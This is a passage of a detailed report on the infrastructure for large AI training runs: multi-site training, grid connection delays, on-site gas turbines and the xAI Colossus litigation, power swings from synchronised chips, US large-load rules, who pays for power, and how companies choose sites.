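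Microsoft announced this in November 2025, but Epoch AI's records show that the Wisconsin site wasn't running until spring 2026. The two Fairwater sites therefore can't have shared a training run before then, and Microsoft hasn't named a model that they have trained together since. It also hasn't published the link's capacity, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation above for these sites.

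### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts at a task, which is inference. A site can do this without exchanging gradients with other sites.

A site that only generates attempts sends very little data. An attempt is text, perhaps tens of kilobytes, whereas the gradients in the two-campus example were 32 terabits, or 4 million megabytes. The site needs fresh weights from time to time, but it can keep working with a copy a few updates old. Epoch AI says a lag of two to five updates is common. The chips that adjust the weights still need a fast network among themselves.

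The company Prime Intellect used this division of labour to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. More than 800 machines contributed, and those generating attempts used four times as much computing power as those doing the training. Although Prime Intellect had shown that the work could be spread out, it chose to run the reinforcement learning for INTELLECT-3, its larger successor, in a centralised cluster.

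### Will power limits force companies to split their runs?

Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud, expects data centres to run into the limits of the power grid and developers to spread training over sites that are fairly close together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure CTO claims distribution of AI training is needed*. Microsoft has since gone well beyond nearby sites, and it wrote in 2025 that large training jobs were quickly outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. DriveNets makes the same argument, but it has a commercial interest because it sells the equipment.

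Epoch AI thinks that splitting a run between sites is easier than most people in the field assume, but that companies will put it off as long as they can. A single site has fewer links that can fail and needs permits from fewer authorities. It can also run any future training method, including one that needs much more communication. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to split runs mainly above 10 GW, across campuses of up to a few gigawatts each.

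The two sides agree that splitting a training run across sites works and disagree mostly about when it will be necessary. Single sites have kept growing since Epoch AI published its argument in October 2025. Colossus 2 has passed a gigawatt, and in 90 days it could do about six times the FLOP estimated on forums for the largest runs of 2026.

That margin shrinks quickly if the developer also uses the site for other work. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year and the largest site 3.3-fold, a run would need all of the largest site in a little over four years. If a developer can spare only a quarter of the site, which seems closer to current practice, a run would outgrow that share in about one year.

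Companies may also split runs before they have to, because they have idle chips in many places. *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) describes Google's recent work as an attempt to use such chips. In one Google experiment, extra groups of chips joined a run whenever they were free and left afterwards. When they quadrupled the available computing for half of the work, the run finished in 62% of the usual time, almost exactly the best possible result. Conventional training with the same extra chips took 80% of the usual time.

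## Where does the electricity come from, and how does training strain it?

Companies prefer to keep a training run at one site, so they need several hundred megawatts or more in one place. A new site in the United States may wait years for a connection to the public grid, so some of the largest clusters have started up on gas turbines beside the building. Training also strains its power supply, because all the chips in a run raise and lower their power use at the same moment.

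### Why a grid connection takes years

A company first asks the local utility for a certain number of megawatts at a specific address. The utility then simulates the grid with the new load added, usually working with the regional grid operator, which balances supply and demand across many utilities. Engineers look at the busiest hours of the year and at what would happen if a large line or power plant failed then. If a line or transformer would overload, the utility has to upgrade it before the site can draw its full power.

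The site also needs its own substation, with transformers that lower the transmission voltage to a level the campus can distribute. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) models a typical campus with 34,500 volts between buildings and 480 volts in the data halls. Factories can't keep up with demand for transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers, which often have backlogs of several years.

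Newkirk and colleagues put the whole wait for a grid connection at two and a half to five years, depending on the state. That estimate may be out of date, because it uses records of power plants that joined the grid between 2018 and 2023 as a stand-in for data centres, and the process has since become faster. In October 2026 an official of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power lines, said that a power plant can now complete the process in 375 days at best and roughly two years or more at worst, according to The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers*.

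PJM, the largest American grid operator, runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois. In November 2026 it told FERC that its process suffers from duplicate studies and "speculative requests", which developers file for sites they may never build. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* describes PJM's proposed remedy, a single 12-month study of new loads and new power plants together. PJM expects to take the first applications in late November 2027. A developer who applies then would get an answer around the end of 2028 and might still have to wait for new lines. By comparison, xAI took about eight months to go from bare land to the first running chips at Colossus 2.

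### What a year's delay is worth

A company can skip some of the wait by generating electricity on or beside the site. This is called behind-the-meter power because it doesn't pass through the utility's meter. It usually costs much more per kilowatt-hour than grid power.

| Source of power | Time until it runs | Cost per kilowatt-hour | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public grid | 2.5–5 years | 5.5 cents in Houston, 18.5 in south-eastern California | the wait |
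| New gas plant | 3–4 years | 25–30 cents at 10–20 MW, much less for large plants | shortage of turbines |
| Solar panels and batteries | 2 years | 27 cents in West Texas | land, long cloudy spells |
| Rented gas turbines | months | rarely public | pollution and air permits |
| Fuel cells | about 3 months, by a supplier's account | rarely public | price, limited production |

The first three rows are estimates by Newkirk and colleagues. To compare a cheap source that comes late with an expensive one that comes early, they add the value of the computing a company loses while it waits, at $2.40 per H100-hour. For 100,000 H100s, that is $2.1 billion a year.

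Such a site needs about 131 MW at full load in Newkirk and colleagues' model. Solar power in West Texas costs about 21 cents more per kilowatt-hour than Houston's grid power, which adds at most $250 million a year. Over 25 years, at the model's 7% discount rate, the extra cost is worth about $2.9 billion today. Getting power two years earlier makes up for that cost, but one year earlier doesn't. In their full model, solar panels with batteries on a direct-current network are the cheapest choice at 85% of American locations, or 55% if a gas plant takes three years to build instead of four.

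The $2.40 is probably too high, because a company waiting for power can also wait to buy the chips. At the price Pilz and colleagues estimated for Colossus, $3.5 billion per 100,000 chips, an H100 that lasts five years costs about 80 cents an hour. Subtracting that leaves $1.60. Newkirk and colleagues calculate that the median location breaks even between solar and the grid at $1.61, so at $1.60 solar would beat the grid in only about half the country. They also leave out rented turbines, the fastest gas option and the one xAI chose.

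Solar also needs a lot of land. Newkirk and colleagues allow 4.17 acres per megawatt of panels. If panels average a quarter of their peak output, a site that uses a gigawatt around the clock needs at least 4 GW of them. Those panels would take up almost 17,000 acres, compared with 315 acres for Microsoft's whole Fairwater campus in Wisconsin.

### Other ways to get power sooner

New gas turbines are scarce. Newkirk and colleagues report waits of four to seven years, depending on the model, so a permanent gas plant often takes as long as the grid connection it was meant to replace. Rental companies own smaller, trailer-mounted turbines, and a customer can have dozens running within months. These burn more gas per kilowatt-hour than a large modern plant and release their exhaust close to the ground, often near houses.

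Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they emit very little of the nitrogen oxides that form smog. They still emit carbon dioxide. Bloom Energy, the main American supplier, said in 2025 that it could power an entire Oracle data centre within 90 days. This is the company's own sales claim, and how quickly it could supply a gigawatt depends on its manufacturing capacity.

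A company can also build next to an existing power station. Amazon did this in 2024 at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, whose owner planned to supply the data centre directly. FERC refused to let the direct supply grow from 300 to 480 MW, and the companies switched to a contract that sends the power through the grid.

Most nuclear contracts work that way. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of the Crane plant in Pennsylvania for 20 years, and Google most of the output of Duane Arnold in Iowa, once their owners restart them. The companies are paying for additional electricity, but the contracts don't give their data centres a grid connection. The plants also need grid connections, and all three current restart projects in the United States have used connection rights from other plants. Duane Arnold took over a solar farm's rights.

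Batteries can shorten the wait for a grid connection. If the grid can supply a site except on a few hot afternoons, the site can charge batteries at night and use them on those afternoons. Batteries also smooth the swings in power demand that training causes.

### Colossus: turbines first

xAI had 100,000 H100s running at Colossus 1 in September 2024. A cluster of that size can draw 174 to 203 MW, but the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal company that supplies Memphis, approved only 150 MW for the site, and not until two months later. xAI made up the shortfall with trailer-mounted gas turbines. It started them in June 2024 without air permits, according to International Business Times' *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines*. By May 2025 the site had a 150 MW substation and 150 MW of Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized batteries. xAI removed most of its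 35 turbines after the Southern Environmental Law Center gave notice that it would sue on behalf of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation.

The county health department gave xAI a permit for the remaining 15. SELC appealed, but the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot in December 2025, after a seven-hour hearing at which several members voiced serious concerns, according to SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*.

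For Colossus 2, xAI bought a vacant power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, and put rented turbines on its land. Mississippi lets temporary turbines run for a year without an air permit. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator (MDEQ) wrote to xAI that its turbines would count as "mobile" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer. DeSoto County News points out that federal law treats a turbine as stationary if it isn't meant to be propelled while it works, and xAI's turbines don't move while running.

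The number of turbines rose from 18 in 2025 to 47 by May 2026, according to News From The States, and the company now has 69. The NAACP's lawsuit, which SELC and the environmental law group Earthjustice filed in April 2026, covers 27 of them, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, or about 18 MW each. If the others are about the same size, the 69 turbines can supply nearly 1.3 GW. That is close to the 1,246 MW of IT power Epoch AI estimates for the site, but it would not also cover cooling if every chip ran at full power.

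The NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Nicholas Mailloux, an air-quality researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told reporters that roughly half the plant alone would rank among the country's 25 gas plants with the highest emissions of these gases. In March 2026, MDEQ approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity. SELC appealed that permit too. SELC (2026) argues that MDEQ didn't show that the plant would leave air quality unharmed, and that MDEQ's own rules required xAI to pay for cuts in pollution elsewhere because the area already fails the federal smog standard.

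xAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit. It argued that the turbines are mobile, that the NAACP had no standing to sue, and that only the government may enforce federal law, which would make all such citizen suits unconstitutional. The Justice Department took xAI's side. According to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*, it argued that the company's work was vital to American military operations. The State of Mississippi defended the turbines too, and called the lawsuit a threat to its power to regulate its own environment, as Hardiman, in *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines*, reports.

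Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October 2026 that the federal government could join the NAACP's suit over xAI's Colossus 2 turbines but couldn't end it. On 30 October she rejected all three of xAI's arguments, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* reports MDEQ's reply that it was not a party to the case and not bound by the order, but would follow the law once the litigation ended.

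The judge hasn't ruled on whether xAI broke the law or on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction. On 30 November the federal government asked for permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). xAI, now SpaceXAI, says it will remove the 69 temporary turbines by July 2027 as the permanent plant takes over. The oldest will have run for nearly two years by then.

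The fines are small next to the income from the site, so an order to switch off the turbines would hurt far more. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). If a court counted each of the 27 turbines separately, a full year of fines would total about $1.2 billion, roughly what Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX for one month of computing.

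### Abilene: a grid connection that came early

The Stargate campus in Abilene gets most of its power from the Texas grid. The energy company Lancium had planned the site for bitcoin mining before OpenAI needed it, and had already secured a large grid connection, which is partly why the buildings went up quickly. Epoch AI's figure of 29 months from cleared land to 824 MW excludes the years Lancium spent getting power.

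Crusoe, the developer, also has a permit for about 360 MW of gas turbines on the campus. That is a quarter to a third of the 1.1 to 1.5 GW that Epoch AI estimates for all eight buildings with cooling, so the turbines can keep only part of the campus running in an outage.

On-site turbines can also save money in Texas. Nieboer (2026), in *Load at Play*, explains that large users there pay for transmission lines based on how much power they draw in the busiest 15 minutes of each of the four summer months. A site that correctly predicts those periods and runs its own turbines through them pays much less for the whole year.

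Colossus 2 and Abilene took nearly opposite routes. xAI chose a site first and found power afterwards, whereas at Abilene the connection came first.

### When a hundred thousand chips pause together

The chips in a training run compute and exchange results almost in unison. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an H100's power falls by 80% almost instantly when it switches from computing to communicating. For 100,000 H100s, that is a drop of 56 MW from the chips alone. Such a cluster might take about 1.6 seconds per training step on a very large model, so the swing could repeat more than thirty times a minute.

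Researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA give the most detailed public account of power swings during training in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025). They recorded the power of a large training job on H100 servers and found that most of the variation was at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second. They put the swings at tens or hundreds of megawatts for the largest jobs. Saving a copy of the model or recovering from a fault causes further dips.

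Power plants can't follow such changes. NVIDIA says that generators take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. The frequency of the changes can do more harm than their size. A grid has natural frequencies, and small changes in demand repeated at one of them can build up into large oscillations, as well-timed pushes do on a playground swing. Long transmission lines between regions have natural frequencies below 1 cycle per second, and neighbouring power plants can swing against each other at about 1 to 2.5 cycles per second. The shafts of large turbines twist at 7 cycles per second and above, and too much twisting can crack them.

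The swings that Choukse and colleagues measured overlap with the frequencies of lines and neighbouring plants but are too slow to twist a shaft. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes faster ripples within the computing phase, at 5 to 30 cycles per second, which would reach the shafts' frequency range.

Choukse and colleagues' main example is from January 2019, when a faulty gas plant in Florida set off an oscillation of about 200 MW that stopped only after operators took the plant offline. It caused no serious disruption, and they describe no case in which a training run damaged a grid. They argue that a large training job can cause larger power swings than that plant did, which seems right for a cluster of several hundred thousand chips.

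### Filler work, slower chips and batteries

Utilities can limit how fast a site's demand may rise or fall, how far it may jump within a second, and how much of the variation may lie at dangerous frequencies. Choukse and colleagues tried three ways to stay within such limits.

The simplest way to smooth these power swings is to keep the chips busy while they wait. The team's software, Firefly, checks each GPU every millisecond and starts pointless matrix multiplications as soon as its activity drops. It can hold a chip at full power. Firefly slowed the training job by less than 5% and gave the CPUs that do the checking a good deal of extra work. The filler also shares the GPU with the real job, so a fault in one can crash the other.

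NVIDIA built a similar function into the GB200. The operator sets a minimum power level and a limit on how fast power can change, and the chip burns extra electricity whenever its power draw would otherwise fall below the minimum. The team tested this on real chips with an artificial load, then simulated it on a training job they had recorded. With the minimum at 90% of rated power, the simulated job used 10.5% more energy.

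The GB200's power floor can't be set above 90% of rated power, and short peaks reach 110%, so the power draw of a 100 MW job can still vary by 20 MW. That would be too much for a strict utility that allows only 10 MW of variation.

Batteries in each rack waste much less. They charge while the chips communicate and discharge while the chips compute, which also lowers the site's peak demand. But they would have to be very large to cover the start and end of a run, when the whole cluster's power rises or falls at once. The team therefore recommends batteries for the second-by-second swings and the chips' own controls for starting and stopping, though it tested the batteries only in simulation. The batteries that data centres already have for power cuts are a poor substitute because they last only minutes and aren't meant for constant cycling, according to *Communication Delay Robust Control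 of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026).

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that filler work, run during the gaps at nearly 800 watts per GB200 chip, completely removed the power pulses from a very large training cluster. But the filler computes nothing useful, and if other jobs waste the same share of their power as the one Choukse and colleagues simulated, a 100 MW job would waste more than 10 MW.

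Choukse and colleagues also want training to be less synchronised. Google's method of training in eight separate groups of chips, though developed for other reasons, might help, since groups that pause at different times partly cancel each other's swings in power demand.

Swings in power demand are harder to handle at sites without a grid connection. Colossus 2 has only its own turbines and batteries to absorb them, whereas a campus in PJM shares a grid that carries around 100 GW.

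### When data centres leave the grid all at once

Data centres can also disrupt the grid when they switch to backup power to protect themselves. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230,000-volt line in Northern Virginia out of service. The grid's protection worked as intended, but the brief dip in voltage led data centres to switch to backup generators, which removed 2,970 MW of demand within seconds. This loss of load pushed the voltage too high, and another 1,099 MW dropped off. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW.

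That is a net loss of about 3,800 MW, the largest PJM has experienced and more than twice the size of similar events in July 2024 and February 2025. PJM's operators cut generation and restored the balance within nine minutes, and nobody lost power. "These data centers are too sensitive," said Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee. Wind and solar farms used to do the same thing until their owners changed the settings.

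Many ordinary data centres disconnected from the grid that morning, so the event is not evidence about training. But a gigawatt training campus is a single customer with a single set of protection settings, and it could by itself cause a disconnection about a quarter as large.

In September PJM proposed requiring large computing sites to stay connected through routine faults, and it filed the rules with FERC in November. National rules will take longer. FERC has ordered NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, to submit a first set by 31 December 2026. That set won't specify which voltage dips a data centre must tolerate. NERC expects to settle that in 2027.

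### Could a few idle hours a year free up the grid?

Grid operators build for the busiest hours of the year, so they have spare capacity most of the time. In 2025 Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new demand existing American power plants could supply if the new customers cut back when the system was full. There would be room for 76 GW if those customers gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity, and 126 GW if they gave up 1%. The cuts would typically last about two hours. The study treats each region as a whole and leaves out the limits of individual power lines, so a particular site might not get the power even if its region has enough.

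Software can make such cuts on a small scale. In Phoenix in 2025, the start-up Emerald AI lowered the power of a cluster of 256 GPUs by 25% for three hours when demand was high, by slowing or pausing less urgent jobs. According to NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam*, Emerald AI then ran a trial in the United Kingdom with NVIDIA, National Grid and the cloud company Nebius, which also protected the priority jobs. British grid operators are used to sudden surges in demand. At half-time in a football match against Germany, enough people switched on their kettles to add about 1 GW.

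These clusters ran jobs of different urgency, whereas a large training run is a single job spread across every chip. Slowing part of it slows all of it. An operator could still save the model, pause the run and resume later.

The price of electricity gives owners almost no reason to pause their GPUs. An H100 earns about $2.40 an hour and uses roughly 1.3 kilowatt-hours in that time, including its share of servers and cooling, so pausing it saves money only if power costs more than about $1,800 per megawatt-hour. Prices were around $70 on the hot July days when Texas set its record for demand.

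Getting connected to the grid sooner is a much better reason to accept power cuts. For 100,000 H100s, losing 0.25% of a year's computing costs about $5 million, while a year without power costs $2.1 billion. On these numbers nearly every owner should accept the cuts, yet many are reluctant. They may doubt that the cuts will stay as short as the study assumes, and a cloud company may have promised its customers that the chips will always be available.

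The penalties for failing to cut power use are also severe. Under PJM's proposal, customers who get quicker service in exchange for accepting cuts must reduce their use within five minutes of an order, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). The first failure leads to a 120-day suspension, and the second ends the service. For a site with 100,000 H100s and no other source of power, a 120-day suspension costs about $690 million in lost computing, more than the cuts themselves would cost over a century. Owners can reduce the risk by covering the cuts with batteries or on-site turbines, which again means buying their own power supply.

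### The rules for large customers

Until recently no American rule dealt specifically with customers of this size. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to write rules for customers above 20 MW. On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to defend their existing rules or change them. It asked for quicker studies, protection for other customers against the cost of upgrades, clear terms for data centres beside power plants, and service for sites that can reduce their use on request. The operators filed their proposals in November. FERC hasn't approved most of them, so the rules for new sites are still unsettled.

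In June, FERC approved a faster service from the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in the central states. It connects large customers quickly but lets SPP cut them off when the grid is tight (Howland 2026, *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service*). It lasts up to seven years, as a bridge to an ordinary connection. SPP has since proposed another service that needs no upgrades, but few owners of AI chips would want it as their main supply because SPP would order customers to stop drawing power whenever the local price passed $25 per megawatt-hour.

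FERC also has limits. In October it rejected most of a PJM plan to cut off large customers who don't bring enough new generation, because the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

In PJM, a customer with a power plant behind the meter has so far been able to subtract the plant's output from its demand when it is billed for the grid, even though it needs the grid when the plant breaks down. PJM's new rules would limit the subtraction to 50 MW. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) describes an exemption for factories whose power plant also supplies steam for production, because they stop using power when the plant stops. A data centre that could keep running without its power plant wouldn't qualify.

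Texas runs its own grid, mostly outside FERC's authority, and it made its rules earlier. Senate Bill 6, a state law from June 2025, applies to new customers of 75 MW or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study and disclose whether they have asked for the same power elsewhere in the state, which should reduce speculative requests. Those that connect after 2025 must also let the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency before it blacks out homes.

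### Who pays

New data centres can raise bills in two ways. They need new lines, and they compete with everyone else for the existing power plants.

The competition shows most clearly in PJM's capacity auctions, which pay power companies to keep plants ready. The Energy News Beat reports in *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* that the price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to a capped $325 for 2028/29, and the total annual cost from $2.2 billion to $16.4 billion. Even at that price, PJM fell 6,831 MW short of its target. New Jersey's utility board said capacity prices were the main reason household bills rose by $23 to $28 a month in 2025. FERC blames much of the shortfall on data centres and other large customers, though nobody has shown what share of each bill comes from them.

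The operator of a gigawatt campus would pay about $119 million a year at the capped price, which is small compared with the roughly $30 billion cost of building the site. Households notice the price increase much more than the data center operators who help cause it.

PJM plans a special auction for about 6.8 GW of new supply, which must be running by June 2032. It first proposed spreading the cost over all customers in each zone. FERC suspended that proposal in September 2026, and the Energy Department said in an unusual filing that large users, rather than households, must pay for the power their projects need. PJM promised a revised version by the end of October.

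The November proposals would mostly make large customers pay for their own lines. New England's operator wants a contract with an exit fee, so that a developer who leaves early can't leave other customers with the cost. It would also require customers who want guaranteed service to bring new power supply. SPP would let its other customers share the cost of upgrades for each new connection up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is lower. For any site above 50 MW, the $25 million limit applies, and the owner would pay the rest over as long as 40 years.

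## How do companies choose a site?

Chips cost about the same everywhere, so companies choose a site mainly by how soon they can power them there. Epoch AI finds that American companies plan their largest campuses in the Midwest and the South, in states such as Texas that have plenty of natural gas and less red tape. Companies also consider land, fibre, water, climate, taxes, workers, local politics and national rules. Developers can roughly estimate the cost of most of these factors, and it is small compared with the cost of waiting for power.

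Based on the $2.1 billion a year that 100,000 H100s could earn, delaying a gigawatt of IT power by a year would cost a company about $14 billion, or about $10 billion if it could also put off buying the chips. A month's delay would therefore cost around a billion dollars. Even at $100,000 an acre, Amazon's 1,200 acres at New Carlisle would have cost $120 million, less than a week's delay. A 100 km fibre link to a remote campus would cost about $6 million, based on the roughly $60,000 per kilometre implied by Epoch AI's cost estimate for a network connecting many sites for one training run.

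Taxes are a bigger cost. The servers and networking for a gigawatt cost about $26 billion, so a 5% sales tax on them would be $1.3 billion, and the owner would pay it again on every new generation of chips. Waiving the tax is worth as much to the owner as getting power one or two months sooner. A waiver could settle the choice between two sites that can supply power equally soon, but it won't make up for a year's wait.

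Water matters less than it used to, because developers can cool with electricity instead. Evaporating water removes heat efficiently, but a sealed loop can also pass the heat to the outside air through radiators and fans. Microsoft's Wisconsin campus cools about 90% of its equipment with a sealed loop. The rest uses outside air and needs water "only during the hottest days", according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*. Radiators and fans work less well in a hot climate, so the same chips need more facility power there.

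Construction takes thousands of workers. The Stargate campus in Abilene had about 3,000 on site in July 2025. For a much larger campus in Ohio, OpenAI (2026) expects 35,000 construction jobs over six years and 2,500 permanent ones. A rural county can't supply that many electricians and pipefitters, so most have to come from elsewhere.

### Distance from users

A company can put a training cluster as far from users as it likes, because no user waits for a response during a training run. The company loads the text beforehand and gets a file of weights at the end.

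Distance matters more for inference than for training, but it still adds little delay. A signal in fibre takes about 12.5 milliseconds from Texas to New York and 50 to Tokyo. According to Epoch AI, a model needs about ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer, and even a data centre on the Moon would add only about two seconds.

The comparison slightly favors remote sites, because users also notice the wait before the first word, and some software sends many short requests in a row. A program in Tokyo that made 200 calls to Texas, one after another, would spend 20 seconds waiting on round trips. Self-driving cars and AI-generated video games need much faster replies. But a company can serve chatbot and coding assistant customers from a remote training campus, and several of the largest sites probably both train models and serve customers.

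### From bare land to a gigawatt

Epoch AI measures build times from the first land clearing shown in images or permits to the date a site's facility power reaches 1 GW. In November 2025 it reported a range of 1 to 3.6 years, but most of the end dates were still forecasts. The table updates four of the sites, using the dates in Epoch AI's records and its estimates of each site's cooling overhead.

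| Site | Land before | Clearing began | First chips running | 1 GW of facility power | Time to 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | beside an existing warehouse | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 | Apr–June 2026 | 13–16 months |
| New Carlisle | farmland | Feb 2024 | June 2025 | Mar 2026 | 25 months |
| Stargate Abilene | planned for bitcoin mining | June 2024 | by Sept 2025 | Nov 2026 | 29 months |
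| Fairwater Wisconsin | assembled for a factory | July 2023 | Apr 2026 | by May 2028 (projected) | up to 58 months |

xAI had projected 12 months for Colossus 2 and was at most four months late, which is still very fast. Wisconsin will probably fall outside the 2025 range. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* expects two buildings by February 2027, which would bring the campus to about 880 MW with cooling, and the other nine by May 2028. If some of those nine open early, the site will pass a gigawatt sooner.

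Published build times are often shorter because companies start counting later. According to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025), construction at New Carlisle began in September 2024 and seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI reports bulldozers on the site in February 2024 and the same seven buildings running 16 months later. Epoch AI's count also leaves out the time a developer spends buying land and negotiating for power.

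An existing building can save many of these months. At New Carlisle, about 11 of the 16 months passed before the first roofs were finished, and a company that buys a building can skip most of that stage. It still needs about five months to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and the first running chips when it has no better evidence.

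### Farmland, empty factories and old industrial land

Farmland gives companies room to build the same design many times. Amazon has put up 18 buildings at New Carlisle and cleared land for 14 more, which should bring the campus to 1,925 MW of IT power in 2028. But the developer has to provide almost everything else, including substations and roads.

xAI took the opposite approach with its first cluster, which went into a vacant Electrolux factory in a Memphis industrial park. It took 122 days, although xAI had heard that the job would take two years. For Colossus 2 it bought a warehouse of a million square feet in March 2025, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. The buildings explain only part of the speed, because xAI also used gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid. An empty building rarely has room for a gigawatt, either. xAI's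 sites now spread over four properties in two states, by Cleanview's count.

Prepared land saves time only if the owner is ready to build. Microsoft's Wisconsin campus is on land that the village of Mount Pleasant assembled for a huge display factory planned by Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics maker. Microsoft has since bought 1,900 acres in the area, according to Lockwood's *Mount Pleasant*. The site should have been the easiest in the table to develop, but it is the slowest. Power doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, since the regional grid operator was planning for 1,480 MW of demand from Microsoft there in 2026, four times what the first building needs for its computers. Microsoft changed its plans, pausing early work on a second parcel in January 2025 to review the design and restarting in November, according to Baxtel's *Hyperscale Data Center*.

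Former heavy-industry sites also attract companies because they have old grid connections. The Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant near Piketon, Ohio, enriched uranium until 2001 by a process that used enormous amounts of electricity. OpenAI plans to use the site for an 8 GW campus, with a first stage of 4.25 GW. SB Energy (2026), a subsidiary of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, says it will build and own the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years.

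OpenAI expects the first 800 MW in 2028, "largely using existing AEP infrastructure" (AEP is the local utility). That is less than a fifth of the first stage and less than a tenth of the full campus. The rest depends on new supply, and SB Energy has promised at least 10 GW of new generation, nearly all of it from gas, and $4.2 billion of grid works. The first gas plant, of 1.77 GW, has a public hearing on 10 December, according to O'Connell's *Pike County Power Plant for Data Center Gets Dec. 10 Hearing*.

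The old connection lets the project start at 800 MW without waiting for the new power plants, but it hasn't made the site especially fast to build. SB Energy broke ground in March 2026, so if the chips start in 2028, construction will have taken at least 21 months, compared with 16 at New Carlisle.

The federal government is also more willing than most landowners to lease land for data centres. The Energy Department offered 16 federal sites for them, including Portsmouth, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. The department's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026) argues that leasing federal land speeds up development. Companies have early plans for another former enrichment site at Paducah, Kentucky. Closed aluminium smelters are attractive for a similar reason, since smelting takes hundreds of megawatts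 around the clock. Such land can be contaminated from its earlier use, and the clean-up at Portsmouth, which began in 2011, is still going on.

### Getting local consent

Most Americans don't want a data centre near them. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a Gallup survey from March 2026 in which 71% opposed building AI data centres in their area. It also cites a Pew survey from the summer in which 54% called data centres mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. In a Bowling Green State University poll, 75% of likely Ohio voters said they would oppose one in their community, according to WCPO's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*.

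Opposition has stopped fewer projects than one might infer from these numbers. The same map shows 96 AI sites operating or under construction and only eight listed as contested, blocked or cancelled. The list of eight was compiled by hand and is surely incomplete, so the real number is higher.

A local refusal doesn't always end a project, because different authorities approve the land, the power and the power plant. In 2025 Tucson's city council voted against annexing the site of Project Blue, a data centre on county land outside the city. The developers carried on without annexation, and that December the state utility regulator approved the project's electricity contract by four votes to one, according to Arizona Capitol Times' *ACC greenlights energy agreement for TEP to power Project Blue data center* (2025). Amazon had left the project by then.

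In November 2026, voters in Ashville, Ohio, rejected the village council's deal with the developer EdgeConneX by 1,469 to 331. Sixteen days later, a state board approved the 800 MW gas plant that would power the data centre buildings, as Cleanview's *Ohio Regulators Just Approved a Data Center Gas Plant* reports. Opponents say they will appeal, and the plant still needs an air permit and a pipeline. Ohio's next governor, Amy Acton, campaigned on a "conditional moratorium" on data centres and takes office on 11 January. She will name five of the board's seven voting members, so developers have a reason to seek approval soon.

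Residents have reasons besides the view to oppose new data centres, which compete with households for power from the same plants. On-site turbines also pollute the air nearby. Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026) reports that the first gas plant at Portsmouth could emit more than 9 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, and nearly 2,400 tons of pollutants such as those that form smog and soot, in a county with the ninth-highest cancer rate in the state.

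Developers respond with money and promises about bills. On 18 November the commissioners of Pike County, where the Portsmouth site stands, approved a non-binding outline of a deal finalised at 1:30 that morning (Salley, 2026, *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*). The buildings would be exempt from property tax. In return, the county would get up to $300 million upfront and up to $1.5 billion in payments in place of the tax (Tackett, 2026, *Pike County Residents Pack Waverly Meeting Over Data Center Term Sheet*). The total would be a lot for one of Ohio's poorest counties, but under 2% of the roughly $96 billion that 8 GW of buildings and equipment, excluding servers, would cost on Epoch AI's cost model.

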